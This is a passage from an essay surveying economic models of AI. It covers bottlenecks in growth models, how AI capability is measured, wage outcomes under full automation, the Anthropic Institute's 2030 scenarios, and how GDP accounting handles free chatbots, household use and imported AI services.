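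Whether it carries over to AI is less clear. Part of σ reflects what customers want and how products fit together, and AI needn't change that. A house needs wiring whether a person or a machine designed it. But for most of the period covered by the data, computers needed people to operate them, and an AI agent that can run a project might take over the tasks that kept the computer's share down. Over decades, firms can also redesign products to need less of whatever is scarce, which estimates based on shorter periods would miss.

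*AI and Scale* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a single fixed elasticity is enough. Its model of computer vision includes the cost of training a system, which a large firm can spread over more work than a small one. The model projects that as automation spreads to 23 percent of American firms by 2035, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI will fall from above 1 to below 1. This projection covers only computer vision, and it measures substitution between workers and AI, not between tasks. Still, unautomated tasks could hold growth back only a little at first and a great deal later.

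Using the same σ for every pair of tasks is also crude. With any value below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti mention professional sport as work that people may do for decades, and their equation implies that an economy without professional sport would produce nothing, although other industries, such as steel, would presumably keep producing.

### Could AI remove the weak links faster?

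Coey accepts the paper as an account of the past but finds nothing in the model specific to AI. His criticisms are mostly about what AI might do to the weak links.

In the model, new ideas improve machines by the same proportion at every task they can do. Coey expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks, because automating those pays the most. This fits the model, in which the remaining human tasks take a growing share of spending as other tasks become cheap, so the reward for automating them rises. But inventors have always had this incentive to work on the most expensive human tasks, and machines still took over less than 2 percent of them a year. Higher rewards help, but hard tasks can still take a long time to automate. Jones's example is self-driving cars, which still did only a small part of the world's driving more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA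 held a robot-car race in 2005.

Coey also points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that specifically improves AI. This is probably Coey's best point, because their feedback loop runs through the whole economy, where it is slow, and leaves out AI research, where it could be fastest. The model by Davidson and colleagues does separate research on software and hardware from the rest, and it produces explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about AI research itself, but on indirect evidence. It finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would get in the way, and no direct evidence on how much slow processes would. The gains from a fast loop in AI research would still have to reach hospitals and building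 sites before they showed up fully in GDP.

Another of his proposals is to add digital workers, which investment could multiply much faster than the human population grows. This changes the formal model less than it seems to, because a digital worker is capital that can do a task, and Jones and Tonetti already treat any new way of doing a task, such as using a satellite-guided tractor instead of an ox and plough, as an improvement in capital. But if a firm can copy a good digital worker a million times as soon as it exists, automation might come in a rush instead of at the steady pace of the past.

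AI might also change numbers that the model treats as constant. Coey suggests that it could help scientists find and recombine earlier work, so that new ideas wouldn't get harder to find as quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If AI cut that factor from eight to four, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode even without faster automation. The computer simulation has an even higher Φ, and growth there still takes decades to explode, so this effect matters more for the next century than for the 2030s.

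Coey's last objection is that the model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, while a nurse or a lawyer often works with AI, which could speed up the bottleneck tasks without automating them. Jones and Tonetti would split such a job into smaller tasks and let machines take some of them. They also find no sign in their accounting that people have become better at the tasks they keep, but that finding depends on the automation rate that Deep Research supplied. If that rate is halved, improvement in people and everything else could account for up to 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. Coey admits that extensions to the model are much easier to propose than to build.

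McCluskey disagrees with Jones mainly about robots. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, and puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent. He thinks machine learning became general-purpose about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others, and that this is too recent to show up in Jones and Tonetti's data. As evidence, he cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, showing that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly. He believes the trend will extend to physical work, and that robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade.

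Once that happens, McCluskey argues in Bayesian Investor, σ stops mattering because the remaining weak links won't be human labour. This is true if machines can build everything that production needs, because no task is then scarce. But McCluskey also expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and σ would then determine how much an energy shortage holds back the rest of production.

Human judgement could be another lasting limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent, people checking that work, would prevent a singularity. But that economy would still be about 7 times richer if σ is 0.3, and 100 times richer if σ is 0.5, according to the formula for free tasks.

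McCluskey says he would get his own forecast from Jones's model if he used his own assumptions, so the two disagree about how fast tasks will be automated. By Deep Research's estimate, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. At the historical rate, that share would take nearly 80 years to fall to 5 percent. To fall to 1 percent by 2030, it would have to shrink by a third every year, about twenty times the historical rate. METR has mostly measured software work, so its results are little evidence of whether robots can keep up that pace. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings, running kindergarten classes and sitting up with confused dementia patients for at least several decades. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires.

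## Why is there no standard model of AI's economic effects?

McCluskey and Jones can trace their disagreement to the inputs of a shared model. Most forecasters of AI's effects can't compare their views as easily, because they have no agreed measure of AI capability to put into a model and they disagree about how AI changes production.

### Measuring what AI can do

Growth models need a quantity such as the share of work that machines can do, and benchmark scores don't provide one. Nobody observes that share directly, so economists use substitutes for it.

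| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Which tasks AI could do or speed up | Adoption, links between tasks, new kinds of work |
| Task length | How long a job AI can finish, in hours of skilled human time | Most work outside software, and the share of the economy involved |
| Computing power | How capability might grow as developers spend more on chips | Any tested link between computing power and work done |

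Most exposure scores start from the O\*NET database of occupations. Researchers have compared AI's abilities with those each job requires, matched patents to task descriptions, and asked a language model to rate the tasks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews these methods and warns that exposure describes only what is technically possible. Exposure doesn't predict whether firms will adopt AI or whether anyone will lose a job.

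The economist Philip Trammell, interviewed by Epoch AI, points out another problem with the GPT-4 ratings that Acemoglu and others use. They describe one model at one moment, but forecasting requires a trend over time. At the time of the interview, nobody had repeated the whole exercise for GPT-5. Trammell and Korinek also note that new and often harder tasks keep appearing, so the share of O\*NET tasks that AI can do may make full automation look closer than it is.

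Records of actual AI use can at least show a trend. Korinek and colleagues use a measure based on work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude. By this measure, AI could do 14 percent of the economy's work. The share is 22 percent in office and professional jobs and 1 percent elsewhere. But the measure covers only one company's product, and it counts a task as zero if few people have tried using AI for it, even if AI could do it.

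METR instead records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds about half the time. Trammell admires this method because it has already produced enough results to fit a trend line. But it is hard to convert hours into a share of the economy. METR's tasks are mostly software, and an AI that can finish a day-long programming project may be unable to spend five minutes calming a frightened patient. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who conducted the interview, suggests extending the method to other work.

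GATE and some similar models use computing power instead. They assume that a system trained with some very large amount of computing power could do all work, and then draw a curve from today's systems to that point. Trammell told Epoch AI that the curve "just seems totally made up", and Ho, whose organisation built GATE, largely agreed.

The shape of the curve matters a great deal, even when its start and end are fixed. Suppose full automation needs 10,000 times as much computing power as today's best systems used. If automation advances evenly with each tenfold increase, a hundredfold increase automates half of the remaining work. If most tasks need nearly the full amount, the same increase automates almost none.

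Computing power is also a poor guide to capability when algorithms are improving. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have.

Trammell would rather wait until AI has taken over whole categories of work, and extrapolate from that. Researchers might find, for instance, that each doubling of model size halves the work left to people. This would be a big improvement, but if AI goes quickly from automating very little to automating everything, the data will arrive too late to be useful.

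### The email and the call

A forecast might be wrong even if it were based on a perfect list of the tasks AI can do. Pamela Mishkin, an OpenAI researcher who helped produce the GPT-4 ratings, gave Trammell an example to explain why. She had to write him an email about the limits of task-based models and then discuss it with him on a video call.

Suppose the email takes her half an hour and the call another half hour. A language model could write the email in seconds. But she would then need, say, 40 minutes to absorb the email's argument and terminology well enough to use them on the call, so it is quicker to write it herself. AI therefore saves her no time, although a forecaster who saw that it could do one of her two tasks would expect her output to double.

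Trammell draws three conclusions about forecasts from task-based models:

- The gains may come later than the forecasts imply, because AI must be able to do both linked tasks before it saves any time.
- They may come more suddenly. Once AI can also handle the call, it saves the whole hour at once.
- They may eventually be larger. Mishkin does both tasks because each helps her with the other, but one person can only do so much. An AI system with a large memory could use what it learned from millions of emails on its next call.

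Ho wondered whether researchers could fix this by defining tasks better. Trammell doubts that any single definition would work, because only some emails lead to a call. He also suspects that economists think in terms of tasks partly because of the data they happen to have. He says the first modern task-based model appeared in 1998, just as O\*NET was becoming available.

Mishkin's example shows that a small measured effect today doesn't rule out a large one later. But the same argument can be used to excuse any forecast that hasn't come true. Its importance depends on how much work is linked this tightly, which nobody has measured. Trials have found real savings on single tasks, such as answering customers' queries, so plenty of work is not linked this tightly.

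### What does AI do to production?

Economists also disagree about what AI does for the people and firms that use it. The main possibilities are easiest to see in one workplace, such as a law office:

- **AI takes over tasks.** It reviews contracts, and the junior lawyers who used to do so need other work.
- **AI makes people faster.** The juniors still review contracts, but each takes half as long. If σ is 0.5, clients respond to the lower cost by ordering about 41 percent more reviews, and the office needs about 29 percent fewer hours of work on them.
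- **AI lets people do more kinds of task.** A clerk can now draft a simple will. The clerk gains, and lawyers lose some of the premium they earned for a scarce skill.
- **AI supplies predictions.** Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide decisions into prediction and judgement. AI estimates how likely a court is to enforce a clause, while a lawyer decides how much risk the client should take. Cheap prediction can make good judgement more valuable.
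- **AI shares knowledge.** Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs model firms in which less knowledgeable people handle routine problems and pass hard ones upwards. AI that works on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only advise mainly benefits the least knowledgeable.

Whether AI replaces the juniors or speeds them up hardly matters for total productivity, since under Hulten's theorem the gain depends only on the cost saved. But it greatly affects how income is divided between labour and capital. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does or assists with 12 percent of the economy's work by 2030 and makes that work 57 percent more productive. If AI only assisted people, and the return on capital didn't change, labour would keep its 60 percent of income. If AI replaced people in all of that work and created no new tasks for them, labour's share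 would drop to about 54 percent.

Experiments haven't settled which account is right, and the answer may vary by job. Trammell and Korinek list studies in which AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers, including in coding, customer service and legal analysis. It widened the gap in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* rejects the idea that judgement will stay human, because AI agents increasingly plan and decide for themselves. The weak link in its model is the people who check the work. Firms that can't afford to check everything have a reason to use unchecked work, so measured output can rise even if much of it is not what people wanted. Automating junior jobs makes people who can check work scarcer, because they learn to check it by first doing it.

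The training problem is a good reason to doubt models with a permanent supply of experienced human judges. The shortage of checkers is less certain. The paper warns that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots, but machines can already check some work cheaply, for example by running tests on software.

### Wages when machines can do everything

The choice of model matters most for wages under full automation, where two reasonable models can give opposite answers.

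In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. People can still work, and their pay depends on how much computing power their work saves. If replacing an electrician for an hour would use computing power that could otherwise produce $40 of goods, the electrician can earn up to $40 an hour.

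Restrepo shows that total wages in this economy never fall below their level before AGI. If some workers set up a zone without AI and worked exactly as they used to, they would produce as much as before. In an efficient economy, this move can't raise total output, so the work they left must have been worth at least as much.

This fits the earlier point that a machine costing $2 an hour would hold wages to about $2 an hour. If machines can make everything that cheaply, competition lowers prices too, and $2 buys at least as much as an hour's pay did before.

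The guarantee applies to workers as a group, so some can still lose. Labour's *share* of income also falls to zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 10^26 to 10^28 for all of humanity. The world's computers might eventually reach 10^54.

As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument fails if production needs another scarce resource. For example, people in the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land. Cunningham treats AGI as additional labour, starting with 100 million human-equivalent systems and doubling the number every year. Cunningham expects fixed inputs such as land, energy and minerals to limit growth eventually. Combining this growing labour supply with a fixed amount of land, much as Trammell and Korinek do, gives a simple model in which wages fall towards zero.

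Let N be the number of workers, human and AI, and T the fixed amount of land. If land receives 5 percent of income, output is

Y = N^0.95 × T^0.05

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

wage = 0.95 × (T/N)^0.05

As N grows and T stays fixed, T/N shrinks towards zero, and so does the wage. With a land share of only 5 percent, this happens slowly. The decline is much faster if land and labour are complements with σ = 0.5. The two-task formula for weak links then applies, with workers and land in place of the two tasks:

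1/Y = 1/N + 1/T

wage = (T/(N+T))²

The table sets output at 1 and the wage at 100 before the AI workers arrive. Land's share of income starts at 5 percent in both versions that include land.

| Workers, human and AI | No scarce land: output | Wage | Land, σ = 1: output | Wage | Land, σ = 0.5: output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 8.9 | 89 | 6.9 | 48 |
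| 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 17 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 708 | 71 | 20 | 0.04 |

If the workforce doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in about ten years. Wages would then be unchanged, 29 percent lower, or close to zero, depending on an assumption about land that today's data can hardly test.

Total income can rise even when wages fall. In the σ = 0.5 case with 100 times as many workers, landowners receive about 14 times the economy's original output. People who own land, or receive some of its rent through the government, would be rich, while those who live only on wages would be destitute.

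Wages can fall even without scarce land. In another model from Trammell and Korinek, investors can fund robots that work alone or equipment that people use. Once the robots are good enough to attract investment, further improvements draw money away from the equipment, which lowers wages. If capital's weight in ordinary production is one third, doubling the robots' productivity cuts wages by 29 percent, and wages rise only if technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

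Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no AI at all, but today's workers would start from partial automation. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth. Computing power may not become abundant as quickly as Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent in 2015–18. They also cited AI's best score of 16 percent on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that some abilities might need enormous amounts of computing power, but the leading model has since almost solved that test.

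Restrepo's result implies that wages can hold up if land, energy and capital expand along with computing power. If they don't, much depends on who owns them.

### Does one theory of research dominate?

Research on explosive growth relies heavily on a single theory of where ideas come from. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell complains that economists have anchored on a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. It is a semi-endogenous growth model, meaning it is built on the research equation discussed earlier, in which ideas get harder to find. In this model, the main obstacle to faster progress is a shortage of researchers, which AI could end.

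Models of creative destruction face a different obstacle. In these models, a firm invests in a new product because it expects to profit until a better one replaces it. A product that costs $100 million to develop and earns $50 million a year has to last two years to break even. If firms expected AI to help rivals replace it within six months, none would invest. Trammell sees something like this among AI developers, who spend heavily on new models and may soon lose their customers to a better one.

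AI could also make the product cheaper to develop. If it cost $10 million, it would pay for itself in about ten weeks, and innovation could speed up after all. The risk to innovation is greater when AI lowers only some of the costs. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the period in which firms can profit from the other stage, and growth falls.

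Another obstacle is that research may not divide well among many researchers. Adding engineers to an assembly line helps, but even an infinite number of them could improve only so much in five minutes. In Jones's model, a sudden hundredfold rise in research effort increases the growth of technology from 1 to 10 percent a year if progress rises with the square root of effort. If progress instead has a ceiling of 2 percent a year, growth might rise only to 1.98 percent.

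But that ceiling might move. Human researchers share what they know slowly, by talking and writing. A single large AI system could hold a whole project in memory, which might remove a limit that has always slowed research. Trammell therefore thinks the standard model could be wrong in either direction.

Historical data don't settle the matter. The best-known study of research productivity, by Bloom and colleagues, estimates only the ratio between the returns to research effort and the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so both could be high or both could be low. Trammell mentions work by James Bessen and a co-author suggesting that ideas haven't become harder to find, and that more research now goes into taking business from earlier innovators. Trammell suggests that without Amazon, which made its founder a multibillionaire, people might shop at Walmart and be only slightly worse off.

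Trammell still thinks growth about ten times today's rate is more likely than not within 50 years, and he would choose Jones's model if he had to pick one. But he complains that too few people have worked out what AI would do under the alternatives.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is the strongest attempt so far at a common framework. Anthropic's research institute published it in September 2026, with an online version that lets anyone change the inputs. Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, hope people will use it to restate their disagreements about AI as disagreements about a few measurable numbers.

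In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. Some displaced workers look for jobs in other fields, which takes time. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
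|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
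| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The framework improves on the simpler forecasts by tracing AI's effects through to jobs and incomes. It also shows that the usual method of converting TFP gains into output gains, multiplying by 1.5, can give too low an estimate. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises 3.1 percent, so this method would put the output gain at less than 5 percent. The model gives 8.3 percent because replacing people with machines creates extra demand for capital.

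In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, since labour receives a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less. Korinek and colleagues estimate that making up that loss would cost about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare. The economy could afford that, but the model includes no mechanism for compensating these workers.

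### How much do the scenarios depend on their assumptions?

The result for wages depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the rental price of capital rises by 1 percent, the capital stock grows by 3 percent. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would produce a smaller increase, but argue that AI mainly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build within a year or two.

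If the response is 1 percent instead of 3, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If capital is available without limit at the current return, the average wage is 30.1 percent higher. So within one model, the same AI can raise or lower wages depending on a number nobody has measured well.

Unemployment depends on how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages can fall freely, they end up 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and unemployment reaches 24 percent. The baseline assumes a speed between these two, and the authors say there is no agreed estimate of how quickly pay adjusts.

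Their σ of 0.5 is also a choice, and Jones has used lower values in his work with Tonetti.

The survey of American adults mentioned earlier shows how the framework turns beliefs into forecasts. Besides asking about use and time saved, the researchers asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked whether AI would work alone and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. The typical respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. The typical forecast was for GDP to be 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

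About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on suitable tasks, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half. These results include only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions.

Measuring capability is also a problem for the survey. The researchers assume that AI able to do all eight tasks could do 95 percent of knowledge work, and they scale the other answers in proportion. They therefore count someone who expects AI to do six tasks as expecting it to do about 71 percent of knowledge work. Nobody has tested this conversion or GATE's conversion from computing power to tasks.

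The model can't produce runaway growth because it leaves out the mechanisms that would cause it. In the model, better technology doesn't make AI improve faster, so any speed-up from AI doing AI research has to be added by whoever chooses the inputs. Robots don't advance quickly, so physical work still limits both production and research. The scenarios also stop in 2030. The authors acknowledge these limits and don't present the extreme scenario as an upper bound. The lack of runaway growth in the results is therefore not evidence that it won't happen.

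Other omissions could make the scenarios too optimistic. The model leaves out financial crises and recessions caused by unemployed workers spending less. It also assumes that displaced workers who find jobs in another field immediately earn the normal wage there, although people who change occupation often take a large pay cut.

### Would one standard model be better?

A standard model would make forecasts much easier to compare. If Acemoglu, Korinek and Epoch AI all had to state how many tasks AI affects, how much people use it and how much it saves, readers could see where the forecasts differ and check the inputs against new data each year. The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so readers would learn little from GDP alone before then.

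But everyone who used a standard model would also repeat its mistakes. If that model were the Anthropic Institute's framework, no official forecast would include rapid feedback from AI research, and if it were Jones's theory of ideas, few people would notice that competition might discourage innovation. Agreement among forecasts would then look like evidence, even though it came only from a shared assumption.

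Trammell told Epoch AI that economic theory is "primarily a destructive project", meaning that models are most useful for showing that something people thought inevitable might not happen. This requires several models because people disagree about what is inevitable. Restrepo's result shows that full automation would not necessarily ruin workers, while the land model shows that it could.

The best arrangement is probably to keep several models but report their forecasts in a standard way. Forecasters could publish the same few inputs and outputs while using different theories of research, wages and tasks. They would also need to say which outcomes their model's assumptions rule out. A finance ministry considering wage insurance or a tax on computing power could then test the policy in an economy where wages rise by 30 percent and in one where they fall by 9 percent.

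## What does GDP leave out when people use AI?

GDP covers what people sell and what governments provide, but leaves out most of what people get free or do for themselves. Most people who use AI chatbots pay nothing for them, and some use them to do work they would otherwise have paid for. Even a perfectly accurate GDP forecast could therefore miss part of what AI does for people.

### How AI enters the national accounts

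The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US government agency that calculates GDP, adds up spending by final buyers: household consumption, investment, government spending, and exports minus imports. It doesn't separately add intermediate inputs, the goods and services that firms use up in making other products, because the price of the finished product already covers them.

The same AI service can therefore enter GDP in several ways, depending on who buys it. The three software examples below come from *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a BEA working paper by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025). Everything except the server is made in the United States.

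| Transaction | Treatment in the accounts | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A household pays $240 for a year of a chatbot | Consumption | $240 |
| A software firm pays $25 to use an AI coding tool for three months, and sells a program for $100 | The tool is an intermediate input and the program is the buyer's investment | $100 |
| A telephone company buys a customer service program with AI in it for $100 | Investment in software | $100 |
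| The telephone company develops the AI and the program itself, worth $50 each | Investment in research and in software | $100 |
| A cloud company imports a server for $100 | Investment of $100, minus an import of $100 | $0 |

In the coding example, $25 of the $100 is the AI company's contribution and $75 is the software firm's. If the firm had paid a human contractor $25 instead, GDP would be the same. The tool raises GDP only if the firm makes more or better software. Highfill and colleagues point out that this gain would be mixed into the firm's profits, where nobody could identify it.

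The data centre boom has added less to GDP than the spending figures suggest because much of the hardware was imported. American firms' purchases of computers grew at an annual rate of 104 percent in the first quarter of 2025, according to Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They expect the services sold from the new data centres to add about as much to GDP as the investment has.

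The American accounts have no separate line for AI, according to BEA's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026) estimates the AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025, a little under 1 percent of GDP. In June, BEA's director promised experimental official figures on AI by the end of the year (Arora 2026).

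### Chatbots that cost nothing

In May 2025, ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users and 15.5 million subscribers to its standard plan, according to figures in *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025). So about 4 percent of users were paying for it.

Serving people who use AI for free is expensive, but it adds nothing to GDP. Suppose an AI company collects $100 from subscribers and pays a cloud company $30 for the computing that free users need. That payment raises the cloud company's contribution to GDP by $30 and lowers the AI company's by the same amount. Household consumption is $100 with or without the free version. If advertisers paid the $30, it would count as a cost of selling their own products.

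Free AI is less of a problem for GDP when people use it at work. A shopkeeper who uses a free chatbot to write advertisements may sell more, and GDP includes the extra sales. But Coyle and Poquiz note that statisticians then can't trace how much the technology industry contributed to the shop.

One proposal is to value free use at the price of the paid version. At $20 a month, free users of ChatGPT worldwide would have received about $92 billion of services a year. But subscribers pay $20 for what the paid version adds to the free one. If the free version disappeared, some of its users would pay $20 and others would pay nothing, so the subscription price is a poor measure of what the free version is worth. Another proposal is to record what free services cost to provide, which is easier to measure but may be far from what they are worth to users.

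### The garage door

Tom Cunningham gives the example of a household that repairs its garage door with a chatbot's help instead of paying a repairer. Suppose the repairer would have charged $300, including $50 for a part. The household buys the part itself and spends an afternoon fitting it. Consumption falls by $250, so GDP does too, although the door works just as well.

(This treats the repair as ordinary consumption. Strictly, national accountants treat a homeowner's repairs as a cost of providing housing to themselves, so the saving would raise the rental income they attribute to the homeowner and cancel out the repairer's loss. The example works without this complication for a car or a washing machine.)

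What happens to GDP after that depends on the household's $250 and the repairer's time.

| What happens next | GDP compared with before |
|---|---|
| The household saves the $250, nobody else spends it, and the repairer finds no other work | $250 lower |
| The household spends the $250 on other things, and the repairer does other work worth $250 | Unchanged |
| The household spends the $250, but the repairer's new work is worth only $150 | $100 lower |
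| The repairer does other work worth $250, and the household works less because it needs less money | $250 lower |

If the household spends the money and the repairer finds equally valuable work, the economy produces everything it did before plus $250 of other goods and services. The household gains $250 in exchange for an afternoon of its time, but GDP stays the same and so doesn't include that gain.

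Measured output stays lower only if people do less paid work or move to less valuable work. That is bad when the repairer can't find a job. But if people choose to work less because they need to buy less, GDP falls and nobody is worse off. If AI reduces demand for only one trade, the repairer will probably find other work in time, but this is less certain if it reduces demand for many trades at once.

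Coyle and Poquiz describe similar cases in which a chatbot sorts patients by urgency or speeds up legal work. People get an equal or better result with fewer paid transactions, so measured output may fall, at least for a while. The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this "output-saving" technical change. Coyle and Poquiz accept that total output may eventually rise as the rest of the economy adjusts.

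The amounts GDP leaves out are modest so far. If every American household saved $250 on one repair a year, the total would be about $33 billion, or 0.1 percent of GDP. Households would need to save that much on about ten repairs a year for the total to reach 1 percent.

### Work at home

BEA estimates the value of unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare but keeps it out of GDP. It has published these estimates in a supplementary account for nearly 30 years (BEA, *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*). Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, finds that home production has shrunk as a share of total output but is still large compared with consumption.

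Even accounts like this could miss AI's effect. Coyle and Poquiz point out that such accounts value the labour people put in, often at the wage of someone paid to do the same work. Suppose planning a holiday takes three hours, and statisticians value each hour at $20. If a chatbot cuts the time to one hour, recorded home production falls from $60 to $20, although the family gets the same holiday. Counting holidays planned or meals cooked would avoid this problem but would need much more data.

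The best evidence on how much AI helps at home comes from *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), which uses browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. People who take up ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers looked at what each household did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that spent much of their time on sites whose functions a chatbot could later perform were more likely to adopt ChatGPT, and the researchers used that difference to estimate its effect.

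Blank and colleagues found that households mostly used ChatGPT for productive tasks such as studying, looking for jobs and finding information. Adopting it didn't change the total time households spent on such tasks, but their leisure browsing rose to about four and a half times its previous level. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient.

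That figure is uncertain because the browsing data show how people spent their time but not what they accomplished. Time on productive tasks didn't fall, and the efficiency gain comes from a model of how households divide their time. The data also exclude phones and everything people do offline. Still, the gain could plausibly be larger at home than at work, since most people are beginners at most household tasks and a chatbot can replace a long search through many websites.

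Korinek and colleagues give no value to household use of AI in their scenarios, even the extreme one, because that use lies largely outside GDP.

### Better AI at the same price

Suppose a chatbot subscription stays at $20 a month while the model behind it improves. If statisticians judge the new version to be twice as good, their price index for chatbots halves, and each subscription counts as twice as much real consumption. If they treat it as the same product, real consumption doesn't change.

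Statistical agencies already make such adjustments for some products, often with a hedonic price index, which estimates how much buyers pay for each feature. This works well for cars, whose features are easy to list. BEA also adjusts its price indexes for packaged software and cloud computing. But Coyle and Poquiz say that official statisticians have done almost nothing to measure the quality of services that AI improves, where the changes are fast and hard to describe. Personalised prices would make this even harder. If an airline sets each fare according to the customer's browsing history, statisticians can't easily say what a ticket costs.

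Quality adjustment can also produce startling figures. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI production grew by about 2,600 percent a year in 2024 and 2025 after adjusting for quality, which means it became 27 times as large each year. Their estimate combines new data centres, more efficient hardware and better algorithms, with algorithms contributing the most. This is useful for tracking what the industry can produce. It is a weaker guide to what users gain, since few people's chatbots became 27 times as useful to them in a year. (How much such growth would add to total real GDP also depends on how statisticians weight it.)

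AI built into older products is even harder to see in GDP. People now use it inside search engines, Microsoft Office and coding platforms, often without a separate charge. In *Review of “Making AI Count”* (2025), the economist Carol Corrado suggests treating such features as quality improvements. Hedonic methods can work in this kind of market because software makers sell many versions with different features.

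### Assets that cost almost nothing to make

Software, films and designs that firms use for several years count as investment. When a firm makes them for itself, statisticians usually value them by what they cost. Suppose a company spends $100,000 of its programmers' time on a program for its own use. With AI, the same program takes a tenth of the time and $1,000 in fees, so the company records $11,000 of investment. Unless the price index for in-house software falls by at least 89 percent, real investment appears to drop even though the company has the same program.

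The programmers will probably use the time they save for other work, which limits the loss to GDP. But if they write nine more equally useful programs, cost-based statistics would record a total of about $110,000 of investment, up from $100,000, even though the company would have ten times as much software.

Market prices could help measure output that firms sell, but economists would still have to decide what to count. Coyle and Poquiz ask what the unit of output is for a song. Ten thousand AI-generated songs could be worth less than one song by Taylor Swift, so neither the number of songs nor their total length would be a sensible measure.

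### Services from somewhere else

AI services often cross borders, as when a British firm pays an American company for answers that come from a data centre in Norway. GDP counts production in the country where it takes place, so statisticians need to know how much of the payment each country earned. Carpinelli and colleagues note that roughly half the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, but that it is unclear how closely the profits companies report match where their computers are. Companies can also move profits between countries through the prices their subsidiaries charge one another.

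Imported AI can lower a country's measured output even when its firms benefit. If a British publisher replaces a £1,000 translation with £50 of American AI, British GDP loses the translator's £1,000 until the translator finds other work. But if the book sells for the same price, the publisher's profit rises by £950, so GDP falls by only the £50 spent on the import. If competition forces the publisher to cut the price instead, readers get the benefit, and a good price index would record it.

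A draft of the IMF's new balance-of-payments manual recommends showing computer and information services as a main category of trade. That would make payments for these services more visible, but when people use a foreign service for free, there would still be no payment to record.

### Is service output inferred from wages?

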